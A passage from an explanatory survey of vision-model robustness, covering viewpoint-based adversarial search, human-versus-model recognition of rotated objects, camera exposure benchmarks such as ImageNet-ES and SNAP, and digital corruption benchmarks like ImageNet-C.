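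*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) describes one such method, ViewFool. It uses photographs of an object from several sides to build a neural radiance field (NeRF), a three-dimensional representation that can generate pictures from new positions. ViewFool then adjusts a probability distribution over camera positions until views drawn from it tend to fool the classifier. An extra term in the calculation rewards spread-out distributions, so the method searches for a region of bad views rather than a single position.

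A model may fail in several separate ranges of viewpoints, for example one above the object and one behind it. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, therefore used a mixture of several viewpoint distributions. With this method they built a test set, ImageNet-V+, and trained classifiers on the views it found. Generated pictures can contain flaws, and a search for errors may find those flaws as readily as difficult angles.

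Failures found in this way need not involve strange angles. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images, 1,000 for each object, with camera positions and lights chosen uniformly at random from fixed ranges. They trained networks on these images and tested them on new ones from the same ranges, so no test angle or light was unfamiliar in the way an upside-down bus is to a network trained on web photographs.

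Madan and colleagues then took images that a network had classified correctly and searched for small changes in camera or lighting that would make it fail. Their evolutionary search tries a batch of slightly different settings, keeps the most promising and varies them again. When it changed the camera, it found an error in over 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% in the camera's position. When it changed the lighting, it found an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. They also extended the method to views near ImageNet photographs and found errors by a ResNet and by CLIP.

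Madan and colleagues explain these errors by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. In a cube whose coordinates each run from 0 to 1, points within 0.05 of at least one face make up 19% of the cube in two dimensions, 88% in 20 dimensions, and nearly all of it in 100. If most images are similarly close to the true border between two categories, a network that places the border slightly wrong will make mistakes near most of the images it gets right. In an artificial dataset with two categories, they found such mistakes near almost every correctly classified point, even though the networks were more than 99% accurate. Only very large training sets helped, and going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many examples.

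The networks trained on rendered objects were much less accurate. A ResNet got 75% right on objects it had seen in training and 70% on new ones. When a network misclassifies a quarter of randomly chosen images, it is less surprising that a search finds an error close to a correctly classified image. The experiment is still good evidence that training on a range of viewpoints does not make a network reliable at every viewpoint in that range. Larger training sets have not removed this sensitivity in photographs either. According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), the outputs of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, can change noticeably when the picture shifts by one pixel.

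How much a worst-case result matters depends on the use. If objects pass a camera at all angles, one bad view in a thousand causes few errors, and the average result is the better guide. If the camera and the objects are always in the same position, every image may show the bad view.

### People and models on the same rotated objects

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, gave people and models the same task. They rendered a 3D model of an object from each of 51 ImageNet categories, without a background, once upright and in 180 random rotations.

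They showed all the rotations to Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, the winner of the earlier comparison by Abbas and Deny. For each object they kept the upright picture, one rotation that the network had recognised and one that it had not. The network recognised all 180 rotations of six objects, so those objects had no picture of the last kind, which left 147 images. Each image came with a correct label and a wrong one, so random guessing would score 50%. If EfficientNet had misnamed the object, the wrong label was its mistaken answer. Otherwise, it was usually the network's second guess.

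The 24 participants first saw each picture briefly, half of them for 40 milliseconds and half for 150. A flickering pattern of coloured squares followed, to interrupt further processing, and then the two labels appeared. Each person saw each object in only one pose. Afterwards they repeated the task with the same pictures and no time limit, and took two seconds per picture on average.

| | Upright | Rotated |
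|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The five vision networks process only images. The last four rows are vision-language models, which take both images and text, and all four date from 2024 or earlier. Ollikka and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro (96.6% on rotated objects), an earlier GPT-4 model (79.7%) and Claude 3 Opus (45.8%). Scores can fall below 50% because the wrong labels were plausible and any answer other than the two labels counted as wrong.

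All five networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were within 10 degrees of upright, so the artificial look of the pictures can't explain why they did worse at other angles.

The way the researchers chose the poses is a more serious concern. They included nearly half of the rotated pictures because those pictures had fooled a neural network, EfficientNet, which puts other neural networks at a disadvantage. Ollikka and colleagues therefore report results separately for the poses EfficientNet recognised and the poses that fooled it. On the recognised poses, the five networks averaged 80.0%, the best, SWAG, reached 82%, and people with unlimited time were nearly perfect. On the poses that fooled EfficientNet, the networks averaged 54.2%, barely better than guessing.

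So a gap of almost 20 points remains without the pictures that EfficientNet had misclassified. That comparison may even favor the networks, since it includes only pictures that a network had classified correctly. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. Weighting the two groups of pictures by that rate gives 0.855 × 80.0% + 0.145 × 54.2%, or about 76% for the average network on random poses, compared with 67.1% on the selected mixture. This estimate is rough because the failure rate comes from a different set of objects.

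Gemini came close to human accuracy on this test, but the reason is unclear. Like people, vision-language models are given the two labels with the picture and can check which one fits better. A vision network scores all 1,000 ImageNet labels without being given the two choices. The three-dimensional models were also publicly available, so pictures of them may have been in Gemini's training data, and Google has published too little about that data to rule this out. A different wording of the question also lowered Gemini's accuracy from 95% to 91% on the poses that had fooled EfficientNet.

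Viewing time made a large difference to how well people recognised rotated objects. At 40 milliseconds, rotation lowered their score by about 20 points, and they did barely better than the vision networks. At 150 milliseconds, the drop was about ten points. Some of the improvement from 150 milliseconds to unlimited time may have come from seeing the labels alongside the picture or from seeing the picture a second time, although Ollikka and colleagues expect that the second viewing had little effect. Many of the pictures that people missed at 40 milliseconds showed a long object, such as a violin or a corkscrew, pointing towards them. Others hid a telling detail, such as the face of a watch.

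### Do models and people fail on the same pictures?

People who saw each picture for 40 milliseconds were almost as accurate as vision networks, but the two could still have failed on different pictures. Counting shared errors is not enough to tell, because two systems that are often wrong will share many errors by chance. Alcorn and colleagues found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified. If AlexNet is wrong on about 97% of random poses, it would misclassify about 97% of those poses even if the two networks' errors were unrelated.

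Error consistency, also known as Cohen's kappa, corrects for such coincidences. Suppose two observers see the same n pictures, and in e of them they are either both right or both wrong. Their observed agreement is c_obs = e/n. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

and error consistency is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

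For example, if two networks each recognise 70 of 100 pictures, by chance they would agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. If they are both right on 60 pictures and both wrong on 20, they agree on 80%, and κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52. κ would be 1 if they failed on the same 30 pictures, and 0 if they agreed only as often as chance predicts.

Ollikka and colleagues computed κ for every pair among the five networks and the people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds. The networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with people's errors. The choice of poses explains a little of this, because it created one group of pictures that is easy for networks and one that is hard for them. Two networks that each classify 80% of one group and 54% of an equally large second group correctly would have a κ of about 0.08 even if their errors within each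 group were unrelated.

Ollikka and colleagues suspect from individual pictures that networks depend on details and people on overall structure. All the networks called a rotated stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its legs resemble matches, while most people got it right. The networks recognised a jellyfish that people often confused with a lampshade, which has a similar shape and colour. This interpretation rests on a few examples, and the researchers note that testing it would require changing the texture of the objects without changing their shape.

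### Newer encoders and real objects

Many current systems add a small classifier or a language model to an existing visual encoder. If a small camera movement greatly changes the encoder's representation of an object, the classifier or language model has to handle that change.

In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured how stable representations are across viewpoints in nine encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP. For each view, they averaged the distance between its representation and those of neighbouring views, and called the view unstable if this average was among the highest 3% for that encoder. They used rendered household products, with one picture every five degrees around each object, and real videos from CO3D.

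An automatic procedure then divided the unstable views into two groups. In accidental views, the camera's position hides the object's three-dimensional structure, as when a painting is seen edge-on. The rest mostly show objects from uncommon directions. On the real videos, simple classifiers, one trained on each encoder's output, were right on 94% to 99.9% of stable views, 74% to 99% of uncommon views and 64% to 87% of accidental views. Accuracy with SigLIP was less than one percentage point lower on uncommon views than on stable ones, while accuracy with DINOv2 was 15 points lower.

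Angle is not the only cause of these losses. In some of the unstable video frames, the image was blurred or something blocked the object. People cannot identify a painting from its edge either, and Michalkiewicz and colleagues did not measure how well people classify these views. The views in the uncommon group also differed largely from one encoder to another. For two encoders, the overlap (the number of views in both groups divided by the number in at least one) averaged 0.12, compared with 0.52 for accidental views. A list of difficult angles made with one encoder may therefore be of little use for another.

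In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested seven encoders, including DINOv3 and SigLIP2, on MVImgNet, a large collection of real objects filmed from several sides. They grouped frames by how far the camera had turned from the first frame, in steps of 15 degrees up to 90. The task was segmentation, which means marking the object's pixels and giving them the right category. They stored the encoder's output for small patches of some views, together with the correct labels, and labelled each patch of a new view by finding the most similar stored patches.

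Each score is the overlap between the predicted and the true region, where 1 is perfect. DINOv3 scored 0.809 when the stored views were 30 degrees apart and 0.773 when only the first view was stored. The same change lowered CLIP's score from 0.755 to 0.701 and that of an encoder called TIPS from 0.667 to 0.462. As the camera moved away from the single stored view, the scores declined gradually, fastest at first. Only TIPS lost more than 10% of its initial score in a single step.

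DINOv3's small loss is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the large losses on rendered objects. The scores measure segmentation among 15 object categories, with labelled examples of the same categories available, and don't show how often a model would name the object correctly. As in CO3D, the camera mostly moved around objects in their usual position, so the test provides little evidence about objects that have tipped over.

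### Vision-language models in 2026

The vision-language model scores in the comparison with people are now two years old. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and five other current systems on 55 benchmarks. Judging by their names, none tests recognition of objects in unusual poses. The closest group of benchmarks covers reasoning about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views. Astra scored 89.6 on it and people 94.1, while the other five systems scored between 66.8 and 77.2. The systems were further behind people on visual recognition, where Astra scored highest of the six at 77.0 and people scored 98.9, but that group doesn't separate viewpoint from other difficulties.

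Other studies test how well models judge rotation. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), nine open-source models detected whether an object had turned with 84.2% accuracy on average, but averaged 39.2% when they had to place the size of the turn in a coarse range. That is close to the 33.3% expected from guessing, and people reached 88.9%. Commercial models did better overall but showed the same pattern. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) cites a gap of more than 45% between people and recent frontier models on mental rotation, which requires imagining how a figure made of cubes looks after a turn.

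Models that can't estimate how far a teapot has turned may still recognise it upside down, because judging a rotation and naming a rotated object are different abilities. A representation that stayed exactly the same from every angle would be ideal for naming the teapot but would contain no information about its rotation.

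## How do lighting and camera settings change accuracy?

In *PUG*'s rendered images, models scored lowest when the intensity of the light changed. But rendered scenes have no shutter or sensor, whereas a real photo taken under a dim lamp can come out black or good depending on the camera settings. Researchers who want to measure the effect of lighting therefore have to control the camera too.

### Shutter speed, aperture and ISO

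Motion blur grows in proportion to shutter time. A cyclist moving across the frame at 1,000 pixels per second blurs over one pixel at a shutter time of 1/1000 s and over 250 pixels at 1/4 s. A shaking camera blurs the whole picture in the same way.

Photographers describe the aperture by its f-number N, the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening. A 50 mm lens with an opening 10 mm wide is set to f/5. The light that enters is proportional to the area of the opening, and therefore to 1/N², so a smaller f-number means more light. A wide opening also reduces the depth of field, the range of distances that appear sharp. A camera focused on a mug may then blur the teapot behind it.

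The exposure is proportional to t/N². Photographers usually express it on a logarithmic scale, as the exposure value at ISO 100:

EV = log₂(N²/t).

Raising the exposure value by one, called a "stop", halves the light. At f/8 and 1/125 s, the exposure value is log₂(64 × 125) ≈ 12.97. At f/5.6 and 1/250 s, it is log₂(31.36 × 250) ≈ 12.94. The second setting admits only about 2% more light, but it halves the motion blur and gives a shallower depth of field.

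To include ISO, which brightens the picture without adding light, photographers subtract a correction:

EV = log₂(N²/t) − log₂(ISO/100).

Under the same lamp, two pictures with the same corrected value are about equally bright, but they can differ in noise. If a detector collects 10,000 photons at ISO 100, it needs only about 156 to produce the same brightness at ISO 6400. The random variation then rises from 1% to 8%.

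### Camera settings in training photographs

Most cameras write their settings into the image file. In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) looked for these records in 13 datasets for training or testing vision models, including ImageNet, COCO and LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images. They found 44.7 million photographs with a recorded shutter speed, f-number and ISO. Most values clustered around a few settings, such as f/2.8 to f/8, ISO 100 to 400, and shutter speeds of 1/125, 1/60 or 1/30 s. Of the photographs with a recorded exposure mode, 72% used a fully or partly automatic mode and 26% a manual one. The exposure values mostly fit well-lit rooms and outdoor scenes.

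The file doesn't record how bright the scene was, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos inferred from the share of automatic settings that most of the photographs are well exposed. The records also survive unevenly across datasets. They exist for 30 to 60% of images in datasets drawn from Flickr and Wikipedia, but only 1 to 6% in those from general web crawls and 3.8% in ImageNet. Four of the 13 datasets supply about 95% of the photographs with all three settings. The survey supports the suspicion that people train models mainly on well-exposed pictures, but its percentages may be wrong for any particular dataset.

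### ImageNet-ES: photographs of a screen

In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) tested other settings by photographing ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a darkroom. They showed 2,000 images from 200 categories and photographed the screen with two ceiling lamps on and then off. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 photographs.

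Under each light, they photographed each of the 1,000 images in the test half five times with automatic exposure and once at each of 27 manual settings. The manual settings combine three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 s), three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16) and three ISO values (250, 2000 and 16,000). The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent for four of their models. EfficientNet-B0 has 5 million weights, OpenCLIP-h 632 million and DINOv2-g 1.1 billion.

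| Model | Original images | Automatic exposure | All manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

With automatic exposure, ResNet-50 lost 54 points of accuracy and DINOv2-g lost about 10. The choice of camera setting mattered as much as the choice of model, since EfficientNet-B0 at its best setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure.

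The average over all manual settings is hard to interpret because it depends on how many unusable settings the experimenters included. The brightest of the 27 settings makes a picture about 164,000 times as bright as the darkest, so for any given scene, many of them would ruin the photograph. With the lamps on, ResNet-50 was right on 4.5% of the pictures at the five worst settings and 79.0% at the five best.

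The "best" column is also optimistic, because Baek and colleagues picked the settings by their accuracy on the test images. This probably raises the scores by no more than a couple of points, since each setting's score under each light comes from 1,000 pictures and has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The larger problem is that a camera in use has no labels with which to find its best setting.

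Surprisingly, ResNet-50 did worse with automatic exposure than with an average manual setting. Baek and colleagues point out that camera makers design automatic exposure to please people, and that some of the pictures ResNet-50 classified best looked too bright to human eyes. But a glowing screen in a dark room is an unusual scene for a camera's light meter, so the low score may be specific to this set-up.

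Switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting. These results are limited evidence about lighting in general because the images were shown on a screen, which produces its own light. A real object is visible only by the light it reflects, and it has a bright side, a dark side and a shadow. Baek and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using real objects or printed photographs instead.

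### Letting the model choose the settings

*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes ImageNet-ES Diverse, a follow-up dataset of 192,000 photographs of printed images. The researchers printed the 1,000 test images on A4 plastic banners, which reflect light as objects do but are flat. They photographed the prints under six combinations of light from two lamps, using the same 27 manual settings and five automatic exposures for each combination.

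Twelve versions of 11 models averaged 90.7% accuracy on the original images, compared with 59.8% on photos of the screen and 34.2% on photos of the prints, both taken with automatic exposure.

The same paper introduces Lens, a method that chooses camera settings for a particular model and scene. The camera photographs the scene at several candidate settings, the model classifies each picture, and Lens keeps the one whose top label has the highest probability. Lens needs no labels or further training. Average accuracy rose from 59.8% to 85.6% on the screen and from 34.2% to 59.8% on the prints.

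Automatic exposure is a weak baseline in these tests, however. Baek and colleagues also report the accuracy at the fixed setting that works best on average across all the models and both datasets. It was 73.4% on the screen and 58.3% on the prints, where Lens did only 1.5 points better. Finding that setting requires labelled pictures, but in a factory with constant light this may be easier than running Lens for every scene.

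Speed is another constraint, because taking all 27 pictures requires 2.41 seconds. Using only the 18 settings with the shortest capture times reduces this to 0.16 seconds. With those 18 settings, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy stayed about the same on the bright screen (78.6% against 77.8%) but fell from 39.6% to 31.4% on the prints, presumably because a dim print needs a longer exposure.

A model can also be confident when it is wrong. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined the pictures that Lens had chosen for CLIP. When CLIP misclassified the chosen picture, its internal representation of that picture was often far from its representations of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The researchers therefore selected the five pictures whose statistics in the encoder's early layers were closest to those of ImageNet. They made many cropped and flipped copies of each and took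 a vote on the label among the copies with the most certain predictions. Accuracy was 87.9% on ImageNet-ES and 67.3% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, compared with 84.4% and 64.7% for the same version of CLIP with Lens. Most of the gain seems to come from the voting, since accuracy was still 87.3% and 66.4% when copies from all 27 settings could vote.

*ADEPT* (2026) offers some evidence on whether settings need to change from scene to scene, though for a different task, estimating distances from a single picture. It covers four scenes and 16 combinations of exposure and gain (electronic amplification, similar to ISO). The settings accounted for 76% of the variation in how far the model's output departed from a reference, and the interaction between scene and settings accounted for another 11%. Because of this interaction, a setting that works well in one scene may work less well in another. These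 shares depend on how widely the experimenters varied the settings.

### How much depends on the set-up?

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) suspected that the way Baek's team had printed and framed the pictures affected the results. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 images and photographed them with a different camera under five light intensities, using the same 27 manual settings.

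They sized their small prints according to their reconstruction of the original procedure, which would print a picture 500 pixels wide at a width of about 2 cm. Their large prints are 13 cm wide. They photographed both sizes at a focal length of 28 mm and again with the camera zoomed in. The table gives the average accuracy of the 12 model versions in per cent, with the original photographs of the same 20 images in the first row.

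| Photographs | Automatic exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Best setting for each image and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-ES Diverse | 28.4 | 49.0 | 51.5 | 74.6 |
| Small prints | 53.9 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 79.2 |
| Small prints, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 60.5 | 81.3 |
| Large prints | 86.3 | 85.1 | 86.7 | 94.7 |
| Large prints, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 87.3 | 95.8 |

With automatic exposure, printing the pictures larger raised accuracy by 32 points, although the lights and camera stayed the same. The size of the object in the frame had a similarly large effect when Borji cropped ObjectNet's photographs. A low score on ImageNet-ES Diverse therefore reflects the detail lost in a small print as well as the light and camera settings.

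The advantage of Lens over automatic exposure also disappeared. It was about 21 points on the original photographs, but automatic exposure did slightly better in all four new set-ups. Twenty pictures are too few to show which method is better when the gap is one or two points, but they are enough to cast doubt on a general advantage of 20 points, because the images and models were the same in every row. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original automatic exposures were darker and blurrier than theirs. They haven't identified the cause, and several things differed from the original set-up, including the camera, the lamps and the focusing, which they did by hand.

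They also photographed four real objects (replicas of a dog, a frog and two cars) under three kinds of light, and Lens again had no advantage on average. There were only 12 combinations of object and light, so one different answer changes a model's score by 8.3 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues use the last column, where someone who knows the labels picks the best setting for each image and model, to suggest that better camera control could improve accuracy. This column exaggerates the possible improvement because a model gets 27 attempts at each image and needs only one correct answer. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being right, 94% of the images would count as correct. The real attempts are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but some of the successes will still be lucky guesses that no method could find without the labels.

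### SNAP: real objects on a table

For the photographs in SNAP, Kotseruba and Tsotsos arranged real objects into 100 scenes on a table covered with grey cloth, with ten scenes for each of ten categories: backpack, tie, water bottle, cup, laptop, mouse, remote, keyboard, phone and comic book. Each scene contains two to five objects of one category in ordinary poses. Two lamps lit the scenes at either 1,000 lux, about as bright as an overcast day, or 10 lux, about as bright as twilight.

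The researchers put a camera on a tripod and varied the shutter speed from 1/4000 s to 30 s, the aperture from f/5.6 to f/22 and the ISO from 100 to 6400, one stop at a time. After discarding pictures that were more than 95% black or white, they had 37,558 images. They sorted these by distance in stops from the camera's automatic setting, so a picture at −1 received half as much light as at that setting, or had the equivalent reduction in ISO.

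Researchers tested 52 models on SNAP: 23 classifiers, 16 object detectors and 13 vision-language models. Only two classifiers, both trained by matching images with captions, were about as accurate on SNAP as on ImageNet. The other classifiers scored 10 to 50 points lower on SNAP. But these scores include every exposure, and all the classifiers did best within two stops of the automatic setting. In that range, eight of the ten best classifiers matched or exceeded their ImageNet accuracy, so for the best classifiers most of the loss came from poor exposure.

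Classifiers lost more accuracy in dark pictures than in bright ones. One large classifier was still right on more than 70% of pictures that were almost black (−5 stops) or almost white (+8 stops), so such pictures evidently contain enough information to identify many objects. Object detectors were more sensitive to exposure than classifiers and did worst on bright pictures. They mostly erred by missing or misclassifying objects, and the boxes they drew stayed fairly accurate.

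With only ten categories, a single difficult one can distort the comparison with ImageNet. Many models trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the phones and often called them iPods, because most of ImageNet's phones are old ones with keys or a hinge. A classifier that recognised 30% of the phones and everything in the other categories would score 93%, losing seven points for reasons unrelated to the camera. This affects comparisons between exposures less, since the same phones appear at every exposure. The 37,558 images also show only 100 scenes. If a model tends to get a whole scene right or wrong, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, however many pictures there are of each scene.

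### Different answers to pictures that look the same

Many of SNAP's images look almost identical despite different lighting and camera settings. For example, at the same aperture and ISO, a picture taken at 1,000 lux and 1/60 s is about as bright as one taken at 10 lux and just under 2 s, so an observer who recognised the object in one should recognise it in the other.

Kotseruba and Tsotsos measured how often models score inconsistently on images of the same scene with the same brightness. They grouped these images, divided the standard deviation of a model's scores in each group by their mean, and called the model inconsistent on that group if the result was greater than 1. Some classifiers were inconsistent on more than 20% of the groups, and even the five most accurate were inconsistent on nearly 10%. The problem also appeared in well-exposed pictures.

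For classification, this measure misses many inconsistencies. If a model is right on a share p of the images in a group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The ratio is therefore

√((1 − p)/p),

which exceeds 1 only if p is below one half. A model that recognises 60% of ten nearly identical pictures gives contradictory answers but does not count as inconsistent. A model that is right on 40% does count. The true rate of contradictory answers must be at least as high as the published one.

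Differences in noise and depth of field probably cause these contradictions, since the objects didn't move and the camera was on a tripod. A model might also respond to traces of the camera's settings that people don't notice. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) examines whether representations contain such traces.

### People and models on SNAP

Kotseruba and Tsotsos asked 43 people and the 13 vision-language models the same questions, which were to name or count objects, either freely or by choosing from a list. Each person saw 200 images on a calibrated monitor in a dark room. Every image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern. Answers in the wrong format counted as wrong.

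Averaged over all exposures and questions, people were right 66% of the time. Four models did at least as well, led by Qwen2-VL-7B with 77%. However, people reached 89% at their best exposure, while the three best models reached 77% to 80%. People's average is low mainly because they did no better than chance on pictures more than three stops too dark. On pictures too bright, they did better than nearly all the models.

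The viewing time was deliberately short because the models process an image in a single pass, and a brief flash followed by a mask limits the extra processing that people do when they look for longer. This makes the comparison of mechanisms fairer, but less useful for predicting whether a person or a model would do better at a real task. In the experiment by Ollikka and colleagues, people with unlimited time scored about ten percentage points higher at recognising rotated objects than people who had 150 milliseconds. Counting up to five objects in a fifth of a second is also difficult, which probably explains much of the gap between the overall peak of 89% and the 98.3% that people reached when they chose the object's name from a list. Four models did better than people on that question.

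Looking for longer might not help participants with the darkest pictures, because a monitor can't make very small differences between pixel values visible, while a program reads the values directly. Participants might have recognised more of the pictures if they had been allowed to brighten them.

The vision-language models were open and had at most about 8 billion weights, so their scores are a poor guide to the large commercial systems of 2026. The more recent camera studies don't fill this gap either. Yuan et al. and Im et al. published in 2026 but tested DINOv2, CLIP and other models from 2023 or earlier.

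### ImageNet-C and digital corruptions

Kotseruba and Tsotsos needed 40 to 60 minutes to photograph one scene under one light, and roughly 170 hours for the whole set. A program can darken or blur the images of an existing benchmark much faster. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was made this way by applying 15 corruptions at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images.

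Several of the corruptions imitate the effects of lighting or a camera. Random noise imitates dim light, and other corruptions imitate poor focus, camera movement, changes in daylight, low contrast and JPEG compression. Others add snow, frost or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected methods that improve the score to make models more robust in general, because the corruptions are numerous and diverse.

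They score each corruption relative to AlexNet. If E₁ to E₅ are a model's error rates at the five levels and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + … + E₅) / (A₁ + … + A₅).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. It is 100% for AlexNet by definition and was 76.7% for ResNet-50. A model can improve this number just by being more accurate on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a second version, in which they subtract each model's clean error rate from its five error rates before dividing.

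Suppose a model's error rises from 20% on clean images to an average of 60% on corrupted ones, while AlexNet's rises from 43.5% to 80%. The first measure compares their errors on corrupted images and gives 60/80 = 75%, which suggests progress. The second compares the increases in error and gives 40/36.5, or about 110%, because the model lost more accuracy than AlexNet did. By the second measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets. These results are old, but researchers still use the benchmark.

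### Can corruptions stand in for a camera?

ImageNet-ES allows a direct test because its pictures come from the same collection as ImageNet-C's. Baek, Park and their team trained ResNet-50 further on a small set of images and varied how they altered the images. The "heavy alterations" in the table are AugMix, which blends several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment, which distorts pictures by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network. The scores are top-1 accuracy in per cent.

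| Training images | Originals | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes and heavy alterations | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropped, resized and flipped, half replaced by photographs of the screen | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
| All of these | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

The heavy alterations improved accuracy considerably on ImageNet-C but not on the photographs in ImageNet-ES. Training on photographs of the screen raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES but only 0.8 on ImageNet-C. These results suggest that the two benchmarks measure different abilities.

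This result comes from one network given a small amount of extra training, and the gain from the photographs may be partly due to the network adapting to that particular screen and camera. In the same study, however, a published version of ResNet-50 that had been trained with both heavy alterations from the start scored 61.4% across all manual settings, 11.2 points more than the ordinary version. It had also been trained on a larger dataset, so the alterations may not be the reason for the higher score.

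There are physical reasons to expect different results from editing a picture and from changing the camera settings. Editing can't recover what the sensor failed to record. If a white mug and the paper behind it were both too bright for the sensor, both have the value 255, and darkening the file turns them the same grey. A shorter exposure would have recorded them as different values. Camera noise arises before the software smooths and sharpens the picture, whereas ImageNet-C adds noise afterwards. ImageNet-C also applies its corruptions separately, but a longer exposure at dusk changes brightness, noise and motion blur together.

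Im and colleagues tested whether digital changes could make up for a badly exposed picture. They took seven methods that improve CLIP's predictions by comparing altered copies of the image, and varied the copies' hue, saturation and brightness as well. On ImageNet-ES with automatic exposure, all seven became less accurate, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On ImageNet-ES Diverse, the best result was a gain of 0.05 points.

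### More realistic blur and fog

Some of the shortcomings of digital corruptions arise because they imitate real optics crudely, and better optical models can reduce them. A common imitation of poor focus spreads each point of the picture into an even disc, but real lenses spread light into irregular shapes that differ between colours. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) compared realistic patterns with discs of matched size or image quality, and found that networks differed in how well they handled the various kinds of blur. Training on the realistic patterns also improved performance on other corruptions by 6.8% on average. Earlier work cited by Hendrycks and Dietterich had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to prepare a network for others.

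Distance matters too. A lens focused on a nearby mug blurs the wall behind it, but a program without depth information blurs both equally. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) presents 20 corruptions, most of which use the distance to each part of the scene. For fog, the share of light that reaches the camera from a distance d is

exp(−βd),

where β is the thickness of the fog. If half of the light gets through from 10 metres away, a quarter gets through from 20 metres and about 71% from 5 metres. The same paper simulates camera movement by generating the views along the camera's path and combining them, so that near objects blur more than distant ones when the camera moves sideways.

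*Omnidata* (2021) trained models to estimate the orientation of surfaces. Those trained on depth-dependent blur coped better with both depth-dependent and flat blur than those trained on flat blur. Both tests used computed blur, so the experiment doesn't establish how the models would do on photographs taken with a badly focused lens.

Software imitates changes in camera exposure most closely when it starts from several real exposures. For research on mobile robots, Gamache, Fortin and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field*, recorded outdoor scenes at several exposure times and wrote a program that uses these pictures to produce an image for any exposure time. Pixel values in these images typically differed from those in a real photograph by less than 1.78%. Long exposures record the shadows and short ones record the sky, so the program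 has information that a single picture lacks. Researchers can use such recordings to compare many ways of controlling exposure on the same drive through a forest, which would be impossible with a single camera taking one exposure at a time. However, SNAP's nearly identical pictures show that even small pixel differences can change a model's answer.

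## Can a benchmark score predict accuracy under new conditions?

A buyer can find out how accurate a model will be under a ceiling-mounted camera by photographing objects with that camera, labeling the pictures and running the model on them. This is slow, and every new camera position requires new photographs. Calculating the accuracy from the model's benchmark score would be easier. In principle, a score provides almost no information about accuracy under conditions that are rare in the benchmark, but real models resemble each other. If models with equal benchmark scores also tend to be equally accurate under the new camera, the score can be used to predict that accuracy.

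### A line on a probit scale

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. For the 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, they plotted accuracy on ImageNet against accuracy on another set of photographs, using only the categories that both sets share. The points lay close to a line. Its r², the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2, 0.95 for ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 for frames from two collections of videos.

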